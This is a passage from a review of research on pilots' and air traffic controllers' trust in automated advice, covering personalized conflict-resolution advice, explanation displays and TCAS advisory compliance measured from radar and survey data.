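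Some experiments outside the airline cockpit do include wrong advice. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp, Chen and colleagues (2016) gave people a planning aid for groups of unmanned vehicles. The more of its reasoning and uncertainty the aid disclosed, the better participants were at accepting its good plans and rejecting its bad ones. Explanations can therefore help users judge a recommendation, not just persuade them to accept it. They probably help most when they expose the error, for example by listing a constraint that the user knows is out of date. An explanation based on the same bad data as the recommendation may not reveal the error.

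The planner experiments support the claim that explanations make advice more acceptable to airline pilots, but they don't show whether explanations help pilots reject wrong advice. One reason not to assume so is that the detailed pictures described in Lee and See's review made pilots more inclined to follow an aid blindly.

### Trust and the decision to hand over a task

Higher trust ratings may not even predict who will use a system. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,200 flight hours. Each aviator handled four tasks at once on a desktop simulator, in four trials of about five minutes. They could switch on automation for any task at any time, and a prompt suggested it if their performance dropped too far. The automation was 70% reliable in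 half the trials and 90% reliable in the rest.

The aviators rated their general tendency to trust automation before the experiment and their trust in this system after each trial. The two ratings were related, but neither predicted how much the aviators used the automation, which depended much more on the type of task.

| Task | Trials in which aviators switched on automation without a prompt |
|---|---|
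| Managing resources | 59 of 68 |
| Tracking a target | 51 of 68 |
| Handling communications | 25 of 68 |
| Monitoring systems | 24 of 68 |

Aviators were also more likely to follow a prompt when they reported a higher workload. They performed better when they used automation more, but they did not report a lower workload, perhaps because they kept checking what the automation was doing.

Ranes and colleagues describe a gap between belief and behavior. Their data are consistent with one, but 17 people are too few to rule out a moderate link between the two. In a sample of that size, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so one of 0.32, which the survey on reduced crews found between trust and acceptance, would usually go undetected. The data better support the conclusion that a trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for watching what people do.

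The aviators used the automation about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable. This could be a failure of calibration, but five minutes may have been too short to notice the difference, and either level may have been good enough for people managing four tasks.

Aviators also left the automation on longer when they had chosen it themselves than when they had followed a prompt. Ranes and colleagues attribute this to a sense of control, and recommend designs that preserve that sense. A simpler explanation is that prompts appeared only after performance had slipped, which left less of the trial for the automation to run. An experiment could test this by prompting some people at the start and comparing them with people who switched the automation on at the same moment without a prompt.

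Pilots may benefit from keeping a task that automation could do. In *Enhancing Pilot-Autopilot Collaboration in Cruising Operations Through Task Allocation* (2025), 24 cadet pilots flew an A320 simulator in cruise with full automation, with only the autothrust off, and by hand. With only the autothrust off, they reacted faster than with full automation, and recordings of brain activity indicated that they were more alert and less drowsy. The increase in workload was not statistically significant. These results fit Bainbridge's argument for keeping operators involved, but they may not apply to experienced pilots. Cadets may find it harder to stay alert while an autopilot flies, or may be more interested in a task they have only recently learned.

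## Controller experiments on automated advice

Researchers have trouble marking a controller's response to advice about a traffic conflict as right or wrong, because many conflicts have several safe solutions. A pilot's reading of a mode label is easier to mark because the label has one correct meaning. A controller may reject a proposed heading because it is dangerous, because another heading would suit the traffic better, or just because they would have solved the conflict differently.

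### One conflict, several safe solutions

Suppose two aircraft are flying at the same level at 480 knots. Aircraft A is heading north and aircraft B east, and each is 40 nautical miles from the point where their paths cross. Both will reach it in five minutes, and the controller has to keep them at least five miles apart.

If one aircraft immediately turns by an angle θ, the closest they will come to each other, in nautical miles, is

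40 × √2 × sin(θ/2).

The first part, 40 × √2, is the current distance between the aircraft. The second part comes from their relative motion. Because their speeds are equal, turning one aircraft by θ turns the direction of their relative motion by θ/2.

A 15-degree turn therefore keeps the two aircraft about 7.4 miles apart. The distance is the same whichever aircraft turns, and whether it turns left or right, so four turns are equally safe by this measure. Turning both aircraft left by 7.5 degrees also gives the same distance, and the controller could instead change one aircraft's level. These solutions differ in which flight they delay, which aircraft passes in front, and how close the two aircraft come to other traffic.

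*Strategic conformance* is the match between a system's solution to a conflict and the solution the controller would choose. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) applies the term to how the system appears to solve problems, so software can conform without reasoning as a controller does. Conformance is also separate from quality, because a system that exactly matched a careless controller would conform perfectly.

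### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

The first large test was part of a European project called MUFASA. Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland took part, with an average of only two and a half years' experience. Westin describes how the researchers obtained advice that was certain to resemble each controller's own work:

1. The controllers solved 16 short scenarios by hand, each containing one planned conflict. There were really only four scenarios, which the researchers rotated and relabeled so that nobody would recognize them.
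2. Over the next two weeks, the researchers turned the recorded solutions into advice.
3. The controllers returned and worked through the scenarios with what they believed was an automated aid. Half of the advice repeated their own earlier solutions, and half came from a colleague who had solved the same conflict safely in a different way.

Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues', agreed with them more and responded to them faster. But they still rejected about 25% of their own solutions.

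That figure is approximate. TU Delft's project page *MUFASA 2* reports that controllers rejected 61 of 256 of their own solutions (23.8%). But eight such solutions for each of 16 controllers would make only 128, and 256 is the total for both kinds of advice, so the page may have mixed the two.

Controllers who rejected their own solutions when they thought a machine had produced them may have been prejudiced against machines, but they may also solve the same conflict differently on different days. The experiment could have contributed too, because some of the "own" solutions were averages of several attempts instead of exact copies. The controllers were also directing other aircraft in each scenario, so the surrounding traffic may have been positioned differently than when they made their original choice.

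### Inconsistency or bias against machines

Westin, Borst and Hilburn followed this up in 2015 with *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, a study of 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. Each controller solved the same right-angle conflict four times, with other scenarios in between to disguise the repetition.

The controllers appeared more consistent when their solutions were classified broadly than when they were classified in detail. Six of the 14 controllers always dealt with the same aircraft first, and seven always turned an aircraft to the right, but only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. Some preferred to turn both aircraft and share the delay. The researchers tried four ways of classifying the solutions, and ten controllers were consistent all four times under at least one of them.

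The observed 71% is only moderate evidence of stable habits in a group of 14, because many people would look consistent by chance. Someone who picks at random between two options has a one in eight chance of making the same choice four times in a row. With four independent classifications of this kind, about 41% of people choosing at random would look consistent on at least one.

Westin later analyzed the manual solutions from all the studies. Controllers were consistent about broad decisions, such as whether to take an aircraft in front of another or behind it, but not about the direction of the turn or its exact angle. A replay could therefore match a controller's broad decision but include details the controller would not choose again, which could account for many of the rejections. To confirm this, researchers would have to show that the least consistent controllers also rejected their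 own solutions most often.

The test for bias against machines was inconclusive. The researchers told five experienced controllers that some advice came from a controller and some from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 pieces of advice, which left almost no room for the source to make a difference. In a questionnaire, they rated the advice labelled as human as slightly safer, and as more like what they would have done themselves. Their ratings may therefore reflect a small bias, but the experiment can't show whether it affects which advice they accept.

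Two of the experienced controllers also said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, so they complied without much trust in the particular solution. They had little reason to refuse the advice, since the researchers had told everyone that it would always solve the conflict.

The trainees were more selective. They accepted 14 of 18 pieces of advice based on their own solutions and 12 of 18 based on a colleague's. This difference of two could easily be due to chance, but the trainees' 22% rejection rate for their own solutions is close to that in the first study.

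### Displays of the safe solution space

In these experiments, controllers also had a display called the Solution Space Diagram, developed at Delft University of Technology. It shows which headings are safe for an aircraft and leaves the choice to the controller. When the controller clicks on an aircraft, a ring appears around its symbol, and the colored parts of the ring mark headings that would lead to a conflict.

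In the invented conflict above, a turn of less than about ten degrees would leave the two aircraft closer than five miles. The ring around aircraft A would therefore be colored from ten degrees left of its heading to ten degrees right. Other nearby aircraft can each block more of the ring. The controller drags the heading line into a gap and sends the instruction.

Controllers who previewed the display asked for a simpler version that shows only the options at the aircraft's current speed. They scroll through the speeds one by one to see whether a different speed would help. A fuller version shows every available speed at once, with the blocked areas appearing as triangles.

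The nine Swedish trainees used both versions. They found the one with triangles more cluttered, but said it made the reasoning behind a solution much easier to understand. They accepted advice equally often with both, and Westin and colleagues suggest that both may already have been informative enough. Neither version explains the system's recommendations. For example, the display can show that turns of 15 degrees left and 15 degrees right are both safe, but not why the system prefers one.

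The display can also influence what controllers prefer. With the triangles, trainees tended to use speed changes more, although three trainees accounted for most of the difference. The advice meant to match their style came from solutions they had made with the simpler display, so it may have fitted less well when they switched to the triangles.

### How MAHALO built personal advice

Replaying recordings works only for conflicts that a controller has already solved. A later European project, MAHALO, tried to have software learn each controller's preferences, then varied how much the software showed about its advice. Westin, Borst and colleagues report trials in Italy and Sweden in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*.

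Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, in six scenarios repeated six times. The researchers planned to train a separate neural network on each person's solutions. The network would receive a picture of the solution-space display and pick a solution such as "turn aircraft A 11 to 15 degrees right". But 36 examples were too few for the personal networks to perform well enough to use, so the researchers built the personal models from patterns they found in each controller's solutions. The trials therefore test how controllers respond to personalized advice, but they don't show that software can learn to produce it.

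The controllers received three kinds of advice:

- **Personal** advice followed the controller's own pattern.
- **Group** advice came from a network trained on pooled solutions, 720 for the Italian trial and 1,296 for the Swedish one.
- **Optimized** advice used no controller data. A learning program adjusted an existing algorithm to prevent losses of separation with as little detour as possible.

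Published counts of the controllers who took part in the project differ. Westin and colleagues report 34, but they excluded two because of faulty data, leaving 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, give 35 in their summary and 36 in the main text. The pool of 1,296 solutions, at 36 per controller, implies that 36 controllers completed the first session. Two probably did not return for the main trial four to six weeks later, which would explain the counts of 34 and 36 but not 35.

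In the main trial, an automated agent handled routine work and proposed a heading whenever it detected a conflict. One display showed only a line in the proposed direction, a second added the solution-space diagram, and a third added both the diagram and a written explanation stating the intended separation between the aircraft. Controllers saw each of two conflicts nine times, once for every combination of advice and display. They could accept the heading, adjust it, or change the aircraft's level instead, and in Sweden they could also reject the advice outright.

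### What the MAHALO controllers accepted

Controllers did not consistently prefer the personal advice.

| Trial and angle between the aircraft | Highest agreement | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68 degrees | Optimized | Personal and group |
| Italy, 134 degrees | No overall difference | No overall difference |
| Sweden, 68 degrees | Personal and optimized | Group |
| Sweden, 134 degrees | Personal and group | Optimized |

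Part of the reason may be that the personal models were unreliable. Each was based on only six solutions per scenario, and most controllers varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction and how far.

The optimized advice also differed greatly between the two countries. In Italy it aimed to keep the aircraft 6.6 or 7.7 miles apart, depending on the conflict, and in Sweden more than 10 miles. In the invented conflict above, keeping the aircraft 10.5 miles apart would require a turn of about 21 degrees instead of 15. When the Italian controllers adjusted advice for the 68-degree conflict, they changed the planned distance by an average of 0.54 miles if the advice was optimized and 1.62 miles if it was personal. The Swedish controllers changed optimized advice more, by an average of 2.02 miles compared with 0.70 for personal advice.

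This suggested that controllers cared mostly about the distance. To check, the researchers split the controllers into two groups by how close their usual separation was to the optimized advice. The closer group generally responded better. With the written explanation, for example, the typical Italian controller in the closer group left the planned distance in the 134-degree conflict unchanged, while the typical controller in the farther group changed it by 2.57 miles.

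The pattern is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than a single comparison suggests. Seven measures, three displays and four combinations of country and conflict allow 84 comparisons between the groups. The researchers found 11 significant differences, at least one in the direction opposite to the pattern, though chance alone would produce about four. The optimized advice also appeared early in Italy and late in Sweden, so timing may explain some of the difference between the countries.

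Transparency had no main effect on any measure. If anything, controllers tended to respond worse to advice when they could see more of the reasoning, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Their explanation is that the extra information made it easier to notice when the advice differed from a controller's own preferences. A controller who likes to keep aircraft seven miles apart might accept advice shown as a plain line on the screen, but change the heading after reading that the system is aiming for more than ten. The extra information then lowers acceptance while making the controller's decision better informed.

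The trials may also have underestimated the effect of explanations. They had 18 and 14 participants, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. Controllers who had already seen the same conflict several times may also have needed little help to understand the advice.

Cocchioni and colleagues conclude that highly personalized advice with little explanation works best, because controllers don't need transparency as long as the system is doing the right thing. But a controller doesn't know in advance whether it is, and transparency is one way to find out. In these trials, the "right thing" meant what the controller preferred. The researchers' guidelines are more cautious and call for an explanation when a system departs from the controller's preference.

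### Explanations that experts did not want

Another European project, ARTIMATION, compared three ways of presenting a solution. Hurter, Degas and colleagues tested them on 21 people in Toulouse for *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*. The group probably consisted of 11 experts and 10 students. The paper's summary reverses these numbers, but its participant description and interview results give them, as does a later analysis. Most of the experts were instructors, and the students were about to leave for their first control center.

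The solutions came from a genetic algorithm, which generates many sets of routes, keeps mostly the best ones, combines and alters them, and repeats the process. Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied a proposed solution for up to a minute and then drew the solution they would use. There were three displays:

- The **black box** showed only the proposed routes and the instructions to give.
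- The **heat map** added green and red areas showing which of the routes the algorithm had tried were safe and which led to conflicts.
- The **storyboard** showed the solution step by step, with a less efficient alternative and the latest moment to act.

All 11 experts and six students said they preferred the black box, while three students preferred the heat map and one the storyboard. In the questionnaires, participants rated the black box as more acceptable than either of the other displays, and understood its solutions better than those in the storyboard. Their trust in the advice did not differ significantly between displays, but students trusted it more than experts did.

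The experts explained that the black box was quicker to read. They worried that the heat map would hide information on the radar display, and that controllers might lose track of other traffic while studying an explanation. Some also disagreed with how the algorithm worked. It tended to move as few aircraft as possible, whereas they would sometimes move several so that no single flight had a long detour. An explanation could make this difference clear, but it wouldn't make the solution more acceptable to someone who prefers to spread the delay across several flights.

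In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) calculated a workload index from participants' brain activity, which was significantly lower with the heat map than with the black box. The choice of display accounted for only 1.6% of the variation in the index, and most of the variation came from differences between people. A lower index is also ambiguous, because people may work less hard when a solution is clear or when they check it less carefully. A second index, meant to show whether people are drawn to something or put off by it, did not differ significantly between the two displays.

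Cartocci and colleagues also report that the heat map made participants more willing to use the system, but Hurter and colleagues had concluded the opposite from the same two questionnaire items. The earlier conclusion is more credible, because the average scores that Hurter and colleagues list favor the black box on both items, and every expert interviewed favored it too.

### When controllers want an explanation

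In both projects, the researchers designed the explanations first and then asked controllers for their opinions. Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, instead started by asking controllers when they would want an explanation. They interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries and asked them to imagine that AI had proposed a solution to a conflict in a busy sector. They then went through 11 possible reasons for wanting an explanation.

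| Situation | Wanted an explanation, of eight |
|---|---|
| Writing a report afterwards | 8 |
| Justifying the decision to a supervisor | 7 |
| Learning from the AI | 6 |
| Working out why two similar conflicts got different advice | 6 |
| Disagreeing with the advice | 4 |
| Doubting an unfamiliar system | 1, and 2 more on request |
| Agreeing with the advice | 0, and 1 on request |

Controllers were most likely to want explanations for reports and for supervisors, yet they ranked these as the least important goals on the list and safety as the most important. Their rankings varied too much for the differences to be statistically significant in such a small group, but the pattern makes sense. A report needs reasons and there is time to read them, whereas a controller handling live traffic can use another solution. One controller said they would usually have no use for an explanation after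 rejecting advice.

Few of the controllers wanted an explanation when they doubted an unfamiliar system. One said that people who already distrust a system will also be skeptical of its explanations. This fits Lee and See's account, in which performance is a separate basis for trust. It also fits *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, in which Valle, Lema and colleagues report trials with Spanish staff who plan traffic flows a day ahead. These planners already trusted a program that assigns delays without explaining them, because it works. They mainly wanted a new tool to be effective, and expected to trust it through use. This evidence does not apply directly to controllers, because there is usually time to correct an error made the day before.

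The controllers Fennedy and colleagues interviewed suggested short messages during live operations and fuller explanations afterwards. One proposed a "Why?" button that would highlight the relevant traffic. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes software that takes a similar approach. After an exercise, controllers can replay each conflict and see which strategy the software chose and how it changed the plan. The designers intend this history for training and testing because it would be too much to read while controlling traffic.

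These are predictions by eight people about a system they had not used. They also don't cover the case where a controller and the system make the same mistake, which controllers are unlikely to discover if they don't look for an explanation when they agree with advice.

### Hawk and Falcon

Controllers can understand a system well and still conclude that it does the job badly. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, is developing software agents that propose instructions for aircraft. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes how the project's researchers tested agents against the standards that trainee controllers must meet.

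Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, had controllers think aloud while watching two air traffic control agents run a simulated sector. Hawk follows rules and plans only its next instruction. Falcon calculates plans for many aircraft together. Both agents' displays listed the instructions given so far and highlighted the other aircraft that limited what the agent could do with a selected aircraft. Falcon's display also drew its plans.

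The highlighting helped controllers find faults. In one case, Hawk treated a faster aircraft behind a slower one as a risk. The controllers saw that it was only 12 knots faster, a difference they called "basically nothing". It would gain one nautical mile every five minutes. They concluded that Hawk was too cautious, and they could identify which judgment had made it so.

In another case, Hawk kept an aircraft on an assigned heading after the controllers thought it could safely return to its own route. They called this "over controlling". It wasn't dangerous, but a competent controller would have released the aircraft. Falcon's full plans were useful but harder to follow, because they contained so much to interpret. One controller said they grew steadily more negative as an agent repeatedly failed to act early on a pair of aircraft.

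Procter and colleagues conclude that an agent can be transparent and safe and still lose controllers' trust if it does not meet their professional standards. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), based on observation in operations rooms, likewise describes controllers as continually adjusting their trust through experience. The Bluebird results are preliminary, and Procter and colleagues do not say how many controllers took part. The controllers were also watching rather than managing traffic themselves, so they had time to discuss details they might otherwise have missed.

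The study still fills a gap left by the acceptance experiments, because the controllers had real faults to find. Their loss of confidence in Hawk showed that the transparent display was working as it should, though a designer who measured success only by trust ratings might have counted it as a failure.

It is less clear whether the controllers' standards were always right. Some preferences have a practical reason, such as returning an aircraft to its own route early so that there are fewer instructions for someone to remember. Others may be habits learned from a particular instructor. To tell the difference, researchers need to measure how each solution affects separation, delay and workload, as well as ask controllers what they think of it.

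### Personalized advice and bad habits

Advice that resembles a controller's own work could overcome the early distrust that keeps people from trying a new tool. In 2015, Westin and colleagues suggested that a system could start by closely matching each controller's solutions and then gradually introduce better ones, eventually training the controller. Matching also has little downside when a conflict has no clearly best solution.

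The system could copy a controller's bad habits along with the good ones. Suppose a controller usually leaves only 5.5 miles between aircraft. In the invented conflict above, this requires a turn of about 11 degrees, and an error of little more than one degree would bring the aircraft within five miles of each other. A 15-degree turn would leave a margin of almost five degrees. A system that learned the controller's habit would keep proposing the 11-degree turn, and the controller would probably find it reasonable.

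Personalization can also cause problems for teams. A controller who takes over a sector has to understand what the previous controller was doing and why. This is easier when controllers share methods, and tools that adapt to each person may make their methods less alike.

Westin raises the more basic concern that conformity can increase trust without making the system more reliable. In that case, personalization makes trust less calibrated. A controller could come to trust a poor system because its solutions look familiar, or distrust a good one because its solutions look unfamiliar.

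One compromise is to personalize only the choices for which several answers are equally good. The MAHALO researchers suggest letting controllers adjust the target separation while the system optimizes the rest. Minimum and maximum values would prevent the system from copying a dangerous preference. Cocchioni and colleagues also recommend testing personalized systems against the usual performance targets, even when controllers are consistent. *Evaluation of a Decision Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* describes a system that responds to a controller's weaknesses instead of copying them. It offers advice only after the controller's own decisions have repeatedly made the traffic more complicated.

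Most of the evidence for personalization has the same limit as NASA's planner experiments. It measures whether people accept advice, not whether they accept good advice and refuse bad advice. All the MUFASA advice was safe, so a controller who accepted everything without checking it would have had a perfect score.

People sometimes accept wrong advice. Westin and colleagues cite an experiment in which an aid gave students a wrong diagnosis 20% of the time. One group agreed with it in most trials, even when it was wrong. Trained controllers may do better, but that isn't certain, because some experienced Swedish controllers accepted advice they disagreed with.

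An experiment could test whether the familiarity that makes personalized advice acceptable also makes controllers check it less carefully. Researchers would record a controller's solution to a conflict, add a third aircraft that makes that solution unsafe, and then offer the old solution as advice. They would repeat the test with a colleague's solution. If familiarity has this effect, controllers should miss the new danger more often when the advice is their own solution.

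## Records and observation of advisory systems in service

Because a TCAS resolution advisory calls for one particular maneuver, a pilot's response is easier to judge right or wrong than a controller's response to advice about a conflict. Aircraft also transmit their advisories to ground radar stations, so researchers can compare what TCAS commanded with what the aircraft did on ordinary flights, without asking the crew. Controllers' tools leave no such simple record, so researchers have studied their everyday use by observing operations rooms and talking to staff.

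### Why an advisory can sound when nothing is wrong

TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, tracks the aircraft from the replies, and estimates how soon each one will reach its closest point. *Pilots' use of a traffic alert and collision-avoidance system (TCAS 2)*, an early simulator study, describes a system that commands a climb or descent if the aircraft will come unsafely close within 20 to 25 seconds. The system's designers assumed that the pilot would start to respond within five seconds and then change vertical speed at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity.

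A climb or descend advisory calls for a vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute. A level-off advisory is an instruction to stop climbing or descending, and it often sounds when the controller has separated the aircraft correctly. Suppose one aircraft is climbing at 3,600 feet a minute, or 60 feet a second, toward its cleared level of 20,000 feet, and another is cruising at 21,000 feet. At 19,500 feet, the climbing aircraft is 1,500 feet below the other and would reach the other's level in 25 seconds if it kept climbing at that rate. If their paths also cross at about that time, TCAS can issue a level-off advisory, although the crew was already about to level off with the required 1,000 feet of separation.

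TCAS calculates risk from closing speed and vertical speed and does not use the clearance. This is sensible for a last defense, because some level-offs fail and some crews mishear their clearance. But it also means that many crews who hear an advisory have good reason to think it unnecessary. An analysis of US radar data, cited in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017), found that 51% of advisories occurred when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet of altitude.

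### What European radar recorded

*Assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RA* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) examined a year of EUROCONTROL radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. The data covered more than nine million flight hours and contained 1,373 advisories, or one for every 6,567 hours. About two-thirds were level-off advisories.

The main results cover the first advisory an aircraft received in each encounter, if it lasted at least eight seconds. FlightGlobal puts the number of these advisories at 1,184. An advisory counted as "followed" if the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed by the time of the check.

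| Response | At 8 seconds | At 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 16% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 18% |
| Excessive | 4% | 11% |

The second column covers only advisories still in force at 12 seconds. An excessive response is a fault because it can bring the aircraft into conflict with a third aircraft. Drozdowski and Michalski separately scored second advisories, which TCAS issues when it changes its command during an encounter. Crews followed 48% of these after eight seconds.

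The scoring method accounts for most of the third of crews who appeared to steer toward the danger, although the international associations of pilots and controllers called the trend "alarming". If an aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet a minute when TCAS commands a climb, a pilot who responds exactly as the designers assumed does nothing for five seconds, then changes the vertical speed by about 483 feet a minute every second. After eight seconds the aircraft is still descending at about 550 feet a minute, so the study would score this response as "opposite". After 12 seconds it is climbing at almost 1,400 feet a minute, which is close enough to count as followed.

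After experts raised this objection, EUROCONTROL added another scoring method. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) gives both sets of results for 1,176 advisories, after some duplicates were removed. The added method allows for the aircraft's vertical speed when the advisory began, five seconds of reaction time and the expected acceleration. It also separates crews who responded weakly from those who did not respond at all.

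| Response at 8 seconds | Original method | Added method |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | Not separated | 9% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The change is largest for level-off advisories. Under the original method, 315 of 759 were classed as flown in the opposite direction, compared with one under the added method. The 2020 article said that crews in such cases increased the vertical speed instead of reducing it. The revised results show that almost none did; they were reducing it but had not finished after eight seconds. Michalski and Drozdowski say that the original method may overcount opposite responses and that data recorded on board would be needed to confirm this. For level-off advisories, the arithmetic above already makes the added method much more believable.

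The published total for the added method omits level-off advisories that lasted less than 16 seconds. The 8-second figure is still 55% when they are included. The 12-second figure of 54% also omits them and is harder to check.

Radar timing causes smaller errors. The aircraft's message can reach the ground up to three seconds after the advisory begins, which gives crews a little extra time. The software that smooths radar tracks can lag behind a real change in vertical speed, which can make the crew's response appear later than it was.

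### The responses that were really poor

Crews followed climb and descend advisories much less often than level-offs, whichever method the researchers used. By the added method, crews followed 85 of 270 climb and descend advisories (31%) after eight seconds and made no measurable response to 63 (23%). They made no response to 4% of level-offs.

Crews in level flight made no measurable response to 24 of 38 climb and descend advisories, compared with 39 of 232 for crews already climbing or descending. The numbers are small, and the study did not look into the reasons. Crews cruising at their cleared level might think the other aircraft has to move, but radar data can't show what they thought.

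Airline crews also followed a larger share of advisories than business aircraft crews did, 59% against 40% when measured by the added method. The study found no clear difference between Airbus and Boeing aircraft, which suggests that the layout of a particular cockpit is not the main problem.

Poor responses to climb and descend advisories seem to have brought aircraft closer together. Michalski and Drozdowski looked at encounters in which the aircraft passed within a nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. When crews followed a descend advisory, the aircraft passed an average of 393 feet apart vertically, compared with 250 feet when crews did not respond. These averages come from five and nine encounters, so they are only suggestive. One aircraft whose crew did not respond to a climb advisory passed the other with 24 feet of vertical separation.

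Level-off advisories show no such pattern. Some of the largest vertical distances were for crews that the original method had scored as flying the opposite way. These aircraft were still climbing after eight seconds but then leveled off where the controller had cleared them to. One crew took more than 20 seconds to comply and still passed the other aircraft at a vertical distance of 952 feet. That advisory was probably a nuisance alert, and the slow response did no harm.

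### What pilots remember

Before these radar results, EUROCONTROL had surveyed pilots. Existing estimates of how often crews did not follow advisories ranged from 1% to 35%. The survey covered the five years to 2017 and drew 3,800 voluntary responses from 90 countries. SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey* reports that about 36% of respondents had experienced a resolution advisory, and about 15% of those had been on a flight where the crew did not follow one, or did not follow it as commanded. Allowing for pilots who had experienced several advisories, the analysts estimated that crews did not follow about 11% of advisories.

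Much of the difference between the survey and the radar study disappears if weak responses count as following the advisory. In the radar study, crews correctly followed only 38% or 55% of advisories, but a pilot who eased the nose over too gently would probably remember having followed one. By the added method, about 90% of crews at least changed their vertical speed in the right direction, and about 10% did nothing or did the opposite, which is close to the survey's 11%.

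Some of this agreement is luck, because the two studies mostly describe different events. About 46% of the unfollowed advisories in the survey happened below 3,000 feet, compared with only 3% of the advisories in the radar study that called for a change of vertical speed. Another 15% of the survey's unfollowed advisories ended before the crew could respond, and the radar study excluded any advisory shorter than eight seconds.

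Memory and self-selection also affect the survey, which can be roughly checked against the revised radar data. Those data contain 1,256 first advisories in about nine million hours, or about one every 7,200 hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would receive one about every ten years. If advisories were distributed randomly among pilots, about 39% would receive at least one in five years, which is close to the survey's 36%. Only about 1% would receive three or more, but 12% in the survey reported that many. Some pilots fly where advisories are common, but others may have counted traffic advisories as well, or may have answered the survey because they had so much to report.

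### American radar and a simulator

Londner and Moss used a looser definition of a response and a much larger set of records, 80,955 encounters from 20 radars near large US airports, all beginning with a climb or descend advisory. They counted a pilot as responding if the aircraft reached 400 feet a minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, although the advisory calls for 1,500 feet a minute. By this standard, 56% responded.

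Even that figure overstates how often crews responded, because an aircraft already moving the right way could be counted as responding without any action by the pilot. For example, a crew descending to land could receive a descend advisory and just continue the approach. Cases in which the pilot had to reverse an existing climb or descent are more informative. Pilots responded in 29% of these cases, and in only 7% of those where the aircraft was also approaching one of two parallel runways.

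Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, tested airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots flew in a busy stream of arrivals to Dallas-Fort Worth under an air traffic controller, and the researchers urged them to use their best judgment. The pilots complied fully with the advisory in 68% of runs, but on average they complied for 96.6% of the time it lasted.

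Both numbers can describe the same behavior. If the average covers all the runs, the pilots were out of compliance for 3.4% of the time overall. All of that time falls in the 32% of runs with a lapse, so in those runs the pilots were out of compliance for about a tenth of the advisory on average, or about three seconds of a 30-second advisory. From the same data, one researcher could report that a third of pilots failed to comply and another that pilots complied almost perfectly.

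| Study | What counted as complying | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michalski and Drozdowski, original method | Required vertical speed after 8 seconds | 38% |
| Michalski and Drozdowski, added method | As much change as a standard response allows in 8 seconds | 55% |
| Londner and Moss | 400 feet a minute in the right direction within 15 seconds | 56% |
| Pilot survey | The pilot remembers that the crew followed it | About 89% |
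| Pritchett and Fleming | Compliance for the whole advisory | 68% of runs |
| Pritchett and Fleming | Average share of the advisory's duration | 96.6% |

The right figure depends on the question, so none of these should be quoted as "the" compliance rate. A designer who needs to know whether the aircraft will move far enough in time should use radar measurements of vertical speed. An airline that wants to know how often its crews decide to ignore TCAS needs the share of crews who did not respond, and then has to ask them why.

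### When ignoring an advisory is reasonable

International rules require crews to follow a resolution advisory unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. A crew may have to disregard one because of high ground, a more urgent warning such as a stall warning, or an aircraft that cannot climb fast enough. The survey's analysts also considered it legitimate not to follow advisories that were false, ended too quickly or came from traffic on closely spaced runways. They found that crews may have had a legitimate reason in about 38% of the cases where they did not follow an advisory.

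The most common reason for not following an advisory, at 45%, was that the crew could see the other aircraft or was already avoiding it. The analysts did not accept this as valid. US guidance, however, lets crews disregard an advisory if they have definitely seen the aircraft that caused it and can stay safely clear.

The US exception makes the most sense on approaches to parallel runways. TCAS often gives unnecessary advisories there, the crews often have each other in sight, and obeying a climb advisory usually means abandoning the landing. When pilots did not respond to an advisory on a parallel approach, it was a climb advisory in 92% of cases. These pilots behaved much as if they were weighing the disruption of a needless response against the chance that the advisory was necessary.

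The same calculation gives a different answer for a level-off advisory at cruising altitude. Obeying delays the climb by perhaps half a minute. If ignoring a necessary advisory is 1,000 times as bad as that delay, obeying is worthwhile whenever more than about one advisory in 1,000 is necessary. Ignoring one can therefore be a mistake even if the pilot correctly believes that nearly all level-off advisories are unnecessary.

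Seeing an aircraft is also weaker evidence than it feels, and the pilots' association warns crews not to assume that it is the one on the TCAS display. Some refusals may not be deliberate. *Training pilots for collision avoidance* reports that when TCAS conflicted with other traffic information, some pilots were confused about what TCAS had advised, while others disagreed with it. Realistic training increased compliance in these situations.

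Londner and Moss built a model of which advisories pilots respond to and applied it to nearly four million simulated encounters. Collision risk was higher than when every crew had the same average chance of responding. Pilots in the model were less likely to respond in the encounters where a response would have helped most. If real crews behave this way, their judgment about when to respond is poorly calibrated. But the model was trained on recorded encounters that were mostly safe, and pilots may well respond more often when the danger is obvious.

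### Why coordinated advisories leave little room for judgment

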